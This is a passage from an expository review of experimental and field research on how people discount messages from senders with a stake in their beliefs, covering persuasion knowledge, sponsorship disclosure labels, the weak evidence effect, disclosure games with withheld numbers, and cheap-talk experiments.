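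Neither version fits the trading experiment fully. If people read observed events correctly, there should be no naive trades at a visible price, but the rate was 19%. If people are equally cursed about observed and hypothetical events, the rate should not have fallen from 37%. The disclosure game would test the two versions more directly. Some receivers would guess after the sender has kept quiet, and others would state in advance what they would guess if he did. On Cohen and Li's account, only the second group should overestimate him, while on Fong and colleagues' account, both groups should, by the same amount.

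## Noticing that the sender wants something

In economists' models, cursed and level-k receivers know from the start that the sender has a stake in their decision. A person reading a product review or talking to a shop assistant has to notice this for herself. If she doesn't, she has no reason to think about how the sender chooses what to say. Marketing researchers and psychologists have studied this step more than economists have.

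### The persuasion knowledge model

The standard account in marketing research comes from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). Friestad and Wright complained that earlier theories of persuasion left out what ordinary people know about persuaders. In their model, the receiver (the "target") draws on three kinds of knowledge when a sender (the "agent") approaches her. A car buyer, for example, has topic knowledge about cars, agent knowledge about the particular dealer, and persuasion knowledge, which is her beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work, whether they are fair, and how to cope with them. According to Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, Wright had sketched part of this in 1986 as a "schemer schema".

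Suppose the dealer mentions that another buyer is coming at four o'clock. If the shopper takes this as information about the car, she hurries. If she thinks dealers say this to make people hurry, she takes it as information about the dealer instead, and may also begin to reinterpret his earlier friendliness. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Depending on her goals, she may then walk out, bargain harder, or buy the car anyway because she likes it.

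The model therefore predicts that she will react, but not how far her belief should move. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival buyer exists, and that dealers mention every real rival. If they also invent one in a quarter of the cases where none exists, her belief after the remark should be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. If they always invent one, it should stay at 0.2. She can recognise the tactic without knowing how often dealers invent rivals.

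Persuasion knowledge can make people trust a sender more as well as less, though most researchers have assumed that it makes them sceptical. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson report four studies in which people who drew on it could find a sender more credible. This makes sense if some tactics are evidence that the sender can be trusted. A shopper who understands why a seller offers a money-back guarantee may also understand that a seller of shoddy goods could hardly afford one. In a later paper, *Priming Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson argue that many experimenters have biased their results by using sceptical prompts to get participants thinking about persuasion.

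In the meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), persuasion knowledge usually led people to cope more actively and judge marketers less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) still see a need for theory to explain the effects researchers have demonstrated.

### When people become suspicious

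Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that people use persuasion knowledge only once they infer that a salesperson may have a motive for what he or she does. They expected people to be more likely to infer a motive when it comes easily to mind and when they have enough spare attention to think about it. They compared participants who played a customer, and so had a purchase to think about, with others who only observed. The salesperson flattered the customer either before the purchase, when the motive was more obvious, or after it.

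Busy customers and observers both used the salesperson's motive in judging him when it was obvious. When it was less obvious, the customers found him more sincere than the observers did, so mental load mattered most when the motive had to be inferred. This puts receivers at a disadvantage, because the person deciding is usually busier than a bystander, and the sender often controls both how much the receiver has to think about and how obvious his motive is.

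People also see persuasion where there is none. Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020), in *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, found across five studies that people with a stronger urge to make sense of their surroundings detected more of both real and imaginary persuasion, while people who were better at doing so had more accurate beliefs. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, report that persuasion knowledge rises with advertising spending up to a point and then falls, so more experience with marketing doesn't always add to it.

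### What a sponsorship label does

One way to make a motive easier to notice is to label it. In many experiments, some people see paid content with a notice that it is paid, and others see the same content without the notice. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, pooled 57 data sets covering formats such as product placements, blogs and advertising games. They expressed each effect as a correlation, corrected for measurement error.

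| Response | Average correlation with the label |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.11 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −0.13 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 (not significant) |

The first two effects are about as large as consumer researchers usually find. *How Much Have We Learned About Consumer Research?* (Eisend, Pol and colleagues, 2024) reports an average effect of 0.28 across 222 meta-analyses. The effects on evaluation are less than half that size, and a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's attitudes. The 2020 meta-analysis used an old, lenient check for missing null results, so the true effects may be even smaller.

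In a statistical model that linked the label to people's attitudes through intermediate steps, recognising that something was an advertisement helped people remember the brand but had almost no overall effect on what they thought of it (−0.02). Understanding the persuasive intent had a much larger effect on attitude (−0.33) and no significant effect on memory. A label raises understanding by only 0.26, so its effect on attitude through understanding is about 0.26 × −0.33, or −0.08. The link between understanding and attitude is also only a correlation, with both measured in the same people. Someone who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see a motive behind its advertising.

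Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's review of 21 studies, *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, found that awareness of disclosure labels was rather low, but that the labels did activate persuasion knowledge in people who noticed them. In the later meta-analysis, the effect on recognition was 0.40 in samples where everyone was aware of the label and 0.21 in other samples.

Labels also raised recognition more when they included the word "advertising", by 0.42 compared with 0.20 for other labels. Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade raised understanding of that intent by 0.45, compared with 0.20 for those that didn't. Recognition rose by only 0.02 among children and adolescents, compared with 0.30 among adults, though the figure for minors rests on only ten estimates. Labels did less damage to brand attitudes in more recently collected data, while their effects on persuasion knowledge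 held steady.

The timing result is the hardest to reconcile with Bayes' rule. A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whether she learns of a motive before or after the message. In the meta-analysis, a label shown after the content lowered brand attitudes by 0.35, but labels shown before or during it lowered them by only 0.05. The effects on credibility were −0.42 and −0.01. These comparisons are mostly between different studies, there are fewer than twenty estimates for late labels, and people may overlook an early label because they are waiting for the programme to start. But people may also go back and discount an impression they have just formed, and adjust little when the warning comes first.

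When people discount a message only after hearing it, however, the discount may not last. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín pooled studies in which people received a message along with a reason to discount it, such as a source that lacked credibility. When the arguments and the reason for doubt both had a strong initial impact, people became more persuaded over time. This increase was larger when the reason for doubt came after the message. A receiver can therefore notice a sender's motive, discount the message at first, and still come to believe much of it later.

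None of these experiments shows whether people discounted by the right amount. No one knows how much less a viewer should like a soft drink after learning that its maker paid for it to appear in a film, so there is no correct belief to use in calculating a correction share. A blogger who is paid for a review may also like the product. The experiments show that labels make people more aware of motives and slightly cooler towards brands, but a rational audience might react more or less strongly.

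### Trust by default, or vigilance?

Psychologists disagree about how people treat messages that nobody has labelled. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) had American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate each writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (for). When readers thought the writers had chosen their side, they rated writers of pro-Castro essays at about 60 and writers of anti-Castro essays at about 17. When they knew an instructor had assigned the side, the ratings were 44 and 23.

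The gap between the two writers fell from 42 points to 21. If an assigned essay is no evidence of its author's opinion, the correct gap is zero, and the readers had a correction share of 0.5. A benchmark of zero may be slightly harsh, because a convincing essay in favour of Castro could be some evidence that its author sympathised with the cause. But the readers corrected only about halfway even though they knew exactly why the writer had taken that side.

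Readers can discount an essay more when they suspect the writer's motives than when they know he had no choice of side. In *Suspicion of Ulterior Motivation and the Correspondence Bias*, Fein, Hilton and Miller (1990) told some readers that a writer had no choice of side, and others that he had chosen freely but had something to gain from his position. The first group still read the essay as a sign of his real views, as Jones and Harris's students had, but the second group mostly did not. Fein and his co-authors concluded that suspicion makes people think harder about the reasons for someone's behaviour. Their suspicious readers mostly suspended judgement, which is safer than believing the essay but could be too cautious, since a writer may sincerely hold an opinion that benefits him.

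Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory*, argues that people ordinarily presume a message is honest without considering whether it is. They start to wonder only when something prompts them, such as an apparent motive to lie, an odd manner, an inconsistency, or a warning from someone else. He thinks this serves them well, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. Laboratory studies of lie detection fit this account. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found that people correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they called most messages true even though about half were false.

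Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that if speakers could mislead listeners at will, listeners would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. In their view, communication has survived because people have ways to monitor whether a source is competent and well disposed towards them, and whether a claim fits what they already know. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, adds that propaganda, election campaigns and advertising persuade far fewer people than is commonly believed, and that people generally give others' opinions too little weight.

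Mercier's evidence counts against the idea that people believe whatever they hear, but it is weaker evidence that they specifically discount senders who want something. Someone who gives too little weight to everyone's advice will be hard to persuade even if she never thinks about motives. The evolutionary argument is also about averages, and listening can be worthwhile on average even if some senders regularly mislead their audiences.

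The two positions are closer than they sound, since an apparent motive is one of the things Levine expects to end the presumption of honesty. They differ mainly over how much people monitor senders before that point. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers seem to fit Levine's position better, because they could use a motive when it was obvious but didn't look for one.

Children take some years to learn to doubt even obviously self-serving claims. In *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil (2005) told stories in which a character makes a claim for or against his own interests, for example about who won a close race. Older children, unlike kindergartners, believed the self-serving claims less. A second experiment asked why such a claim might be wrong. Sixth graders, like adults, accepted both lying and bias as explanations, but younger children did not accept bias. A child who thinks only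 of lies has no reason to doubt a salesman who truthfully describes his product's best features and omits the rest.

### When weak evidence backfires

If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may become more inclined to acquit. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, and many have treated it as an error. But it could also be good reasoning about a motivated sender, who would have shown stronger evidence if he had it. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) proves that weak evidence can have this effect on a purely rational observer when people report results selectively.

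Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one of them. One contestant wins money if the judge says "longer" and the other if she says "shorter", and the judge knows this.

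Barnett and his co-authors showed 723 participants sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and asked which one each contestant would show first. The participants then acted as judges. They saw one stick from one contestant and rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the average favoured him. In the weak evidence condition, the stick was only an inch past the midpoint in his favour, such as a 6-inch stick from the "longer" contestant.

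In the first phase, 485 participants (67%) expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. Weak evidence for the contestant's case lowered this group's average belief in it to 34.7. The other 238 participants expected contestants to begin with a weaker stick, and their average belief stayed at 50.1. An earlier sample of 708 people gave similar results, with 60% expecting the strongest stick and an average belief of 37.5.

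Barnett and colleagues model the contestant as choosing among his five sticks with probabilities that depend on how persuasive each would be to a judge who took it literally. For the "longer" contestant,

P(show stick s) ∝ P(longer | s taken literally)^β

If β is 0, the contestant picks a stick at random. As β grows, he becomes more likely to show the longest. The judge applies Bayes' rule to this policy. A contestant with a 9-inch stick would probably have shown it, so when she sees a 6-inch stick, she infers that the rest are probably short.

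If every whole length from 1 to 9 is equally likely, a judge who is sure that the contestant shows his longest stick can easily work out the correct belief. Taken literally, a 6-inch stick makes the chance of a "longer" average about 54%. But if 6 is the longest of the five, the others must nearly all be 5s and 6s for the average to exceed 5, and the chance is only 126 in 4,651, or about 3%. The participants who expected the strongest stick had noticed the motive and predicted the tactic, but they corrected for it far too little. They put the chance at 34.7%, a correction share of about 0.37.

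The 3% assumes that judges were certain of the contestants' tactic, and participants may have had doubts. Some may also have avoided the ends of the slider. But the model's best-fitting β was 2.26, which means that a contestant who holds both a 9 and a 6 is only about twice as likely to show the 9 as the 6. These judges updated as though contestants were mildly biased, although they had just predicted that contestants would show their best stick. The other group, who expected to see the second-longest stick, was inconsistent too. Their estimates should have fallen to about 26% after a 6, but did not move.

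When Barnett and colleagues let the model treat participants differently according to their first-phase answers, the fitted weight on Bayesian reasoning about motives was 0.99 in the group that expected the strongest stick. Literal reading better explained the judgements of the group that expected the second-strongest or weaker sticks. This version fitted best, but a rival model, in which people count any evidence below some minimum strength as negative, whoever presents it, fitted nearly as well. The scores were −16.4 and −13.3 on a standard measure where lower is better, each with a standard error of more than 9. The better evidence for reasoning about motives is that the effect appeared only in people who expected contestants to show their best stick, a pattern the rival model does not predict. However, the researchers did not manipulate those expectations, so some other difference between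 the groups could explain the result. Every participant also chose sticks for the contestants before judging, which may have prompted them to think about how contestants choose when they would otherwise have ignored it.

The contest made everyone's motives explicit, and two-thirds of participants could say how a contestant would act on them. Outside the laboratory, a receiver who notices a motive usually knows much less. She has a reason to discount what the sender says, but she cannot work out how much to discount it from the motive alone. The prosecutor wants convictions under every set of rules, yet the correct belief after "guilty" depends on which set applies. As the 6-inch stick shows, the correct belief after seeing true evidence in the sender's favour can be well below the one the receiver started with.

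## What receivers infer when evidence is withheld

According to the unraveling argument, when a sender who cannot lie withholds evidence he is known to have, the receiver should assume that the evidence is as bad for the sender as it could be. Experimenters know what he withheld, so they can check how close she comes to this inference.

### A secret number from 1 to 5

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, brought 324 people, most of them undergraduates, to a laboratory at Harvard Business School for 45 rounds of the disclosure game with five equally likely numbers. In each round a computer paired them anonymously and drew a number, which the sender saw and either reported or skipped. He could not report a false number or a vague one. The receiver then saw either the number or a blank space, and she knew from the instructions that a blank meant the sender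 had chosen not to report. She guessed the number in half steps from 1 to 5 and earned this many points:

110 − 20 × |guess − number|^1.4

The sender earned 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4, so he always wanted the receiver to guess 5. Both players saw the payoffs in a table, so they didn't need the formulas. A perfect guess was worth about half a dollar.

Some subjects kept one role throughout and got no feedback on any round. Others switched roles at random, also without feedback. A third group switched roles and saw the true number, the guess and their own payoff after every round. The figures below are from the 2018 revision of Jin, Luca and Martin's 2015 working paper. The online appendix to their final article has the same figures for the subjects who switched roles without feedback.

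| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
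| Correction share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

In theory, only a sender with a 1 should stay silent. But senders without feedback hid more than half of their 2s, and they were right to, because receivers guessed above 2 after silence. The senders also knew this. When the experimenters asked after the last round what receivers had guessed on average, the two groups of senders without feedback said 2.27 and 2.14.

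Receivers treated silence as bad news and guessed below 3, the guess of someone who ignored it. But without feedback they moved only 60% of the way from 3 to the true average, a correction share of 0.60. Against the equilibrium benchmark, where silence always means 1, their correction shares were 0.38 and 0.36. The empirical benchmark, the true average, is fairer because senders did hide some 2s and 3s, but it may slightly overstate the correction. Given how the game penalised errors, a risk-neutral receiver in the fixed-role group should have guessed about 1.62, slightly below the true average, which gives a correction share of 0.55.

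Receivers without feedback underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s. They thought senders had reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true figure was over 40%. This mistake makes unreported numbers seem higher than they are, because a receiver who thinks senders hide many 2s and 3s will expect a higher number than one who thinks they hide only 1s. Receivers' guesses followed these beliefs closely. When a receiver's stated beliefs implied a hidden number one point higher, her guess was about 0.7 higher.

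### Do the errors survive higher stakes and a longer scale?

Jin and colleagues tested whether receivers would think harder if a guess were worth more than fifty cents. They had the fixed-role subjects make one more decision at ten times the stakes, with each of the 57 receivers facing a computer that withheld a number some earlier sender had withheld. Receivers fell 9.3% short of the most they could expect to earn, not significantly better than the 10.5% in the ordinary rounds. Senders did improve, from 5.5% short to 3.4%. With only one guess per receiver, the data are limited, but they show no sign that receivers had been trying less hard because the stakes were low.

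Another 84 subjects played without feedback using numbers from 1 to 10. When the sender stayed silent, receivers guessed 3.42 on average. The true average was 2.62, and ignoring the silence would have meant guessing 5.5, so their correction share was about 0.72. This share is higher than on the short scale even though the average error was larger (0.80 points compared with 0.48), because the naive guess is also further from the truth on the longer scale. Senders behaved much as before, reporting a 3 out of 10 about as often as others had reported a 2 out of 5.

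The online appendix reports on another 212 subjects, at New York University, who played the five-number game without feedback. They guessed 2.08 when the truth was 1.63, a correction share of 0.67. Jin and colleagues used small groups of these subjects to test two other explanations: that cautious receivers guess nearer the middle of the scale to avoid a large loss, and that kind receivers guess high to help the sender. Guesses were only weakly related to a standard measure of risk aversion, and the relationship was not significant. When 26 subjects made a guess that could no longer affect a sender's earnings, they guessed slightly higher, if anything. Some receivers may have been punishing silent senders with low guesses, in which case the main results understate receivers' optimism.

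### Separating naivety from confusion and kindness

Those tests involved few people, so Jin and colleagues also addressed the problem with a statistical model. They started with the rounds in which the sender reported his number. A receiver has nothing to infer in these rounds, so if she guesses wrongly, she is either confused or doing so on purpose. Fixed-role receivers did make such errors, guessing 4.71 on average when they saw a 5 and 1.25 when they saw a 1.

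In the model, a receiver sometimes picks one of the nine possible guesses at random, and sometimes guesses high because she dislikes earning much more than the sender. After excluding 14 people who got most of the reported numbers wrong, Jin and colleagues estimated that 11% of guesses were random in the fixed-role group, 8% when roles changed, and 5% when roles changed and there was feedback. They estimated that the dislike of earning much more than the sender affected about 4% of guesses in every group.

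They then applied these rates to the silent rounds and attributed the remaining error to naivety. In the model, a receiver's belief after silence is a weighted average of the true distribution of hidden numbers and a distribution in which all five numbers are equally likely. The weight on the second distribution measures her naivety and plays the same role as χ in the cursed formula.

The estimates of naivety are very imprecise because receivers could guess only in half steps. Naivety could be anywhere from 4% to 59% in the fixed-role group, from 3% to 56% in the group with changing roles, and from 0.1% to 14% in the group with feedback. In the two groups without feedback, the model fits best when a receiver who is neither confused nor kind guesses 2. She expects a hidden number of about 1.8 at 4% naivety and about 2.5 at 59%, but 2 is her best available guess in both cases. A finer scale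 would narrow the range, but more subjects would not narrow it much.

Adding naivety brings the model's predictions much closer to the data. In the fixed-role group, the average gap between predicted and actual guesses falls from 1.21 to 0.09. However, the working paper's baseline is too weak, because its predictions without naivety are the same as those for reported numbers, as if receivers could see what the sender was hiding. A receiver with correct beliefs who couldn't see the number would guess 1.5, and the gap would then start at roughly 0.5. Naivety still explains most of the gap that confusion and kindness leave, but the improvement is smaller.

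When Jin and colleagues fitted the model to each receiver separately, most estimates were close to no naivety or to full naivety. The averages alone could not have shown this. If 60% of receivers guessed the true 1.73 and 40% guessed 3, their average would be 2.24, the same as the fixed-role group's. A seller would then face some customers he can't fool and others who don't react to silence at all. The half-step scale makes the individual estimates less precise too, but they correlate moderately with what the same people said about senders (0.52 in the fixed-role group and 0.32 overall).

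### What feedback teaches

All three groups began with similar errors. Only receivers who learned the answer after every round got rid of theirs.

| | Guess and truth, rounds 1–15 | Correction share | Guess and truth, rounds 31–45 | Correction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 and 1.81 | 0.57 | 2.18 and 1.59 | 0.58 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 and 1.88 | 0.48 | 2.09 and 1.67 | 0.69 |
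| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 and 1.90 | 0.73 | 1.50 and 1.46 | 0.98 |

When receivers in the feedback group found out that they had guessed too high, they guessed lower the next time a sender withheld a number. As their guesses fell, senders no longer gained by hiding 2s and did so less often. In the last five rounds, senders reported two-thirds of their 2s and all of their 3s, so the market was unraveling much as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. The changing-roles group without feedback may have learned a little from playing the sender, but the trend was weak.

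Few buyers get feedback like this. A diner who eats at a restaurant with no hygiene certificate in the window doesn't find out afterwards how clean the kitchen was. A regulator could more easily publish a summary of what firms disclose, so Jin and colleagues tested one. After round 45, they showed the subjects whose roles changed how many times senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Suppose the summary had shown that, out of 100 draws of each number, senders withheld 89 of the 1s, 56 of the 2s, 19 of the 3s, 6 of the 4s and 5 of the 5s (close to the actual rates). A receiver would only have to average the withheld numbers to get about 1.75.

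The summary didn't improve receivers' guesses. Over the next five rounds, the average guess in the group without feedback went from 2.13 to 2.17, while the true average fell slightly to 1.61. In the group that had already learned from feedback, the average guess rose from 1.43 to 1.61. Neither change was significant. In an earlier column for the policy site VoxEU, the researchers had described this kind of summary as effective and more realistic than telling every consumer the truth after each purchase. They based that advice on the 2015 version of the study, and the results from the larger groups in the 2018 version don't support it.

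The failure helps decide between the two readings of the cursed formula. If these receivers had been wrong only about the senders' policy, seeing a table of that policy should have corrected their guesses. Jin and colleagues also had 38 of the New York subjects guess numbers that they themselves had withheld as senders. These subjects presumably knew their own policy but still guessed about a third of a point too high. So at least part of the error seems to lie in the inference itself. Five rounds is a short test, though, and nobody showed the receivers how to turn the table into a guess.

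### Why other experiments find more disclosure

Silent senders fared worse in some earlier experiments. In *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, 1989), sellers chose whether to reveal an item's quality before buyers bid for it. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) reports that the market reached full revelation after some learning. The prices and quality of unseen items both fell.

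An auction could make unraveling harder, because the most optimistic bidder wins and sets the price. But it could also help correct buyers' inferences, because a winner who was too optimistic overpays, and if he finds out what he bought, he gets the feedback that corrected Jin and colleagues' receivers. Jin and colleagues object that auctions introduce other biases, such as overbidding for reasons unrelated to disclosure, which make it hard to tell what the buyers inferred.

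King and Wallin (1991) let sellers disclose a range of possible values instead of the exact one. As sellers got more ways to disclose, and buyers didn't know which ones they had, sellers disclosed less completely and buyers were not sceptical enough. This fits the theory, which requires the receiver to know what the sender could have shown her. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the human receivers with a computer that followed a fixed rule. Their senders played workers who could reveal their productivity at a cost. The workers still revealed too little, especially the less productive ones. So some sellers may stay silent even when no buyer is naive.

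Hagenbach and Perez-Richet varied what the sender wanted. Their sender saw two coloured cards and could show the receiver both, one or neither. In some games, as in Jin and colleagues', every sender wanted to be taken for a better type, except the best type, who was happy to be recognised. In others the incentives were circular. Their example is a phone company that has secretly decided whether to start making tablets. If it has decided to make them, it wants its rival to think it hasn't, so that the rival won't prepare. If it has decided not to, it wants the rival to waste money preparing. Either type of company might stay silent, so the rival can't work out what to believe by assuming the worst.

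Receivers did better when senders' incentives to pass for other types did not form a circle. In the simple games without a circle, full revelation matched more than 80% or 90% of the data, depending on the measure. In the circular games, it matched only a small share of the data, even where theory allowed full revelation. In all the games, receivers overwhelmingly ruled out whatever was inconsistent with the cards they saw, and senders who had nothing to gain from passing for another type overwhelmingly showed both cards.

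Part of the contrast with Jin and colleagues comes from the scoring. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's receivers earned money only if they chose exactly the right action, so they needed to know which type was most likely, not how good the silent senders were on average. Someone can misjudge the average and still identify the most likely type. In Jin and colleagues' game, for example, a receiver with χ = 0.4 would overestimate the hidden number by half a point but still correctly think that 1 was most likely. A test that rewards only exact answers can therefore miss a good deal of partial correction.

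Hagenbach and Perez-Richet explain their data with a process of elimination. The receiver first discards readings that the evidence rules out, the sender then discards messages that can't benefit him given how she will read them, and so on. Over 96% of receivers' choices and 85% of senders' choices passed every step. But in many of those cases, the player would have passed the later steps whatever they chose. Where failure was possible, up to a third of choices failed at the fourth step.

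In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, Li and Schipper (2020) found that a similar process explained behaviour quite well in games where every sender wants to look better. Changing the number of possible states made little difference to how people played, but subjects had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of states to another. If that is typical, a shopper who has learned to distrust unlabelled salad dressing may not distrust an unrated restaurant.

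Other researchers have tried to make receivers more sceptical without feedback. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, compared a plain version of the game with one that allowed consultation and one that supplied a context, and found about the same naivety in all three. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which the sender has one or two attributes to disclose. Senders with two attributes disclosed more bad news because they expected receivers to distrust a sender who disclosed only one. Receivers did not become more sceptical, so these senders, unlike those in Jin and colleagues' experiment, misjudged them.

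People's scepticism also depends on what they want to believe. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) compared messages about neutral facts with messages about facts that mattered to the receiver's self-image. Receivers were less sceptical than with neutral facts when the sceptical reading was unflattering, but no more sceptical when it was flattering. Models with a fixed χ do not predict this, because the sender's policy and incentives are the same in each case.

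### Vague disclosure

In Jin and colleagues' study, senders had to be exact or say nothing. Real advertisers can also make claims that are true but uninformative, such as "up to 50% off" or "at least three apples". *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) compared senders who could be vague with senders who had to be precise.

Suppose half the receivers in the five-number game are credulous, so that after any message they guess the average of the numbers it allows. The other half are sophisticated. If senders must either state their exact number or stay silent, those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. Credulous receivers then respond to silence by guessing 3, while sophisticated ones guess 1.5.

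If senders can say "at least" followed by any number that makes the statement true, each does best to name his own number. When a sender with a 3 says "at least 3", credulous receivers guess 4, while sophisticated receivers guess 3, just as Grossman's buyers read "at least six apples" as exactly six.

| | Must be exact or silent | May say "at least" |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous receivers' average guess (the truth is 3) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
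| Sophisticated receivers' knowledge of the number | Cannot tell 1 from 2 | Exact |

Vague language helps the receivers who understand it and hurts those who don't. A rule that requires precision does the reverse, so its overall effect depends on how many receivers of each kind there are. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011), senders with middling news sometimes used vague messages, and receivers did not draw the correct inferences from them.

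### Films, salad dressing and business schools

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells receivers the prior or guarantees that the sender has the evidence. Sellers also have reasons for silence other than misleading buyers, and researchers usually see what people bought but not what they believed.

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that studios withheld their weaker films and that audiences did not fully infer the lower quality. Withheld films earned more at the American box office than their quality would predict, but this advantage disappeared abroad and in DVD sales, when reviews were already available.

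One rival explanation is that studios withhold films that critics dislike but that have a loyal audience, such as low-budget horror, and that these would have sold well anyway. The DVD comparison counts against this, since loyal fans buy DVDs too. It is harder to exclude the possibility that many filmgoers never noticed the lack of reviews. They would behave just like Jin and colleagues' naive receivers, but because they missed the silence rather than because they failed to infer low quality from it, and a notice saying "not shown to critics" might be enough to correct them. In the laboratory, the blank space was in the middle of the screen, and receivers knew it meant that the sender had withheld the information.

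Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. Before the law, makers of low-fat dressings put the fat content on the bottle, while many makers of fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share after the law took effect, which suggests that shoppers had not fully inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat.

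This fits naive shoppers, who had assumed that an unlabelled dressing was about average in fat. It also fits shoppers who hadn't thought about fat until every bottle listed it. Even shoppers who correctly inferred that unlabelled dressings were fattier on average could have learned something from the new labels and switched, because the fat content of those dressings varied a great deal. Telling these explanations apart would have required asking shoppers, before the law took effect, how much fat they thought an unlabelled bottle contained.

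Business schools don't fit the simple theory. Luca and Smith (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure*, looked at which schools publicised their rankings. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's (2018) summary, mid-ranked schools were the most likely to do so and top schools the least likely. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, don't fit the theory either. In 2011 the county introduced hygiene grade cards that owners could choose whether to display, though inspectors still visited every restaurant. According to the American Economic Association (AEA), many of the restaurants with the best scores chose not to display their grades.

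High-quality senders sometimes withhold favourable evidence because disclosing it could make them look worse, which economists call countersignalling. A famous business school is already known to be good, and if it advertised its ranking, it might look as if it needed to. A middling school lacks that reputation, so it gains by advertising its ranking to distinguish itself from the worst schools. Silence can also have simpler explanations. For instance, a restaurant that is already full has no reason to display a rating card in its window.

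Either way, the correct response to silence changes. Suppose that in the five-number game the senders with a 1, a 2 and a 5 all stayed silent. The average hidden number would be 2.67, and a receiver who guessed 2.24, as Jin and colleagues' subjects did, would be too suspicious. A receiver with a second source of information, such as the school's reputation, can distinguish senders who are withholding good news from those who are withholding bad news. Without one, she may do better to stay fairly close to her prior than to assume the worst, so a consumer who infers little from a missing certificate isn't necessarily making the mistake the laboratory receivers made.

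## How far receivers correct claims that may be false

In the disclosure experiments, receivers could believe any number a sender showed them and had to be suspicious only when a sender showed nothing. When senders may lie, receivers have to discount the messages themselves. Since the 1990s, experimenters have tested how well people do this, mostly with small versions of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game.

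### Advisers who exaggerate

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, had 36 Caltech students play 45 rounds with changing partners. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent the message "The number I received is X", where X could be any number from 1 to 5, true or false. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5. She earned points by the same formula as Jin and colleagues' receivers, so she wanted to match the number. The sender wanted her action to be higher than the number by a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which she knew:

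sender's points = 110 − 20 × |number + bias − action|^1.4

In theory, a sender with no bias should tell the truth. With a bias of 1, he can credibly reveal only whether the number is a 1. With a bias of 2, he can credibly reveal nothing, so the receiver should ignore him and choose 3.

| Bias | Correlation of number and message | Correlation of message and action | Correlation of number and action (theory) | Receiver's average points (theory) |
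|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 (1.00) | 101.3 (110.0) |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 (0.65) | 86.9 (91.4) |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.32 (0) | 80.6 (80.8) |

Senders revealed less as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But even with a bias of 2, messages carried some information, when in theory they should have carried none. Experimenters call this overcommunication, after Cai and Wang (2006). *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* also found that senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on their messages, than theory predicts. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) describes both results as established by 25 years of such experiments. It reports that less information gets through as interests diverge, but that receivers could still infer more than theory predicts because senders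 exaggerate naively, adding some amount to the truth.

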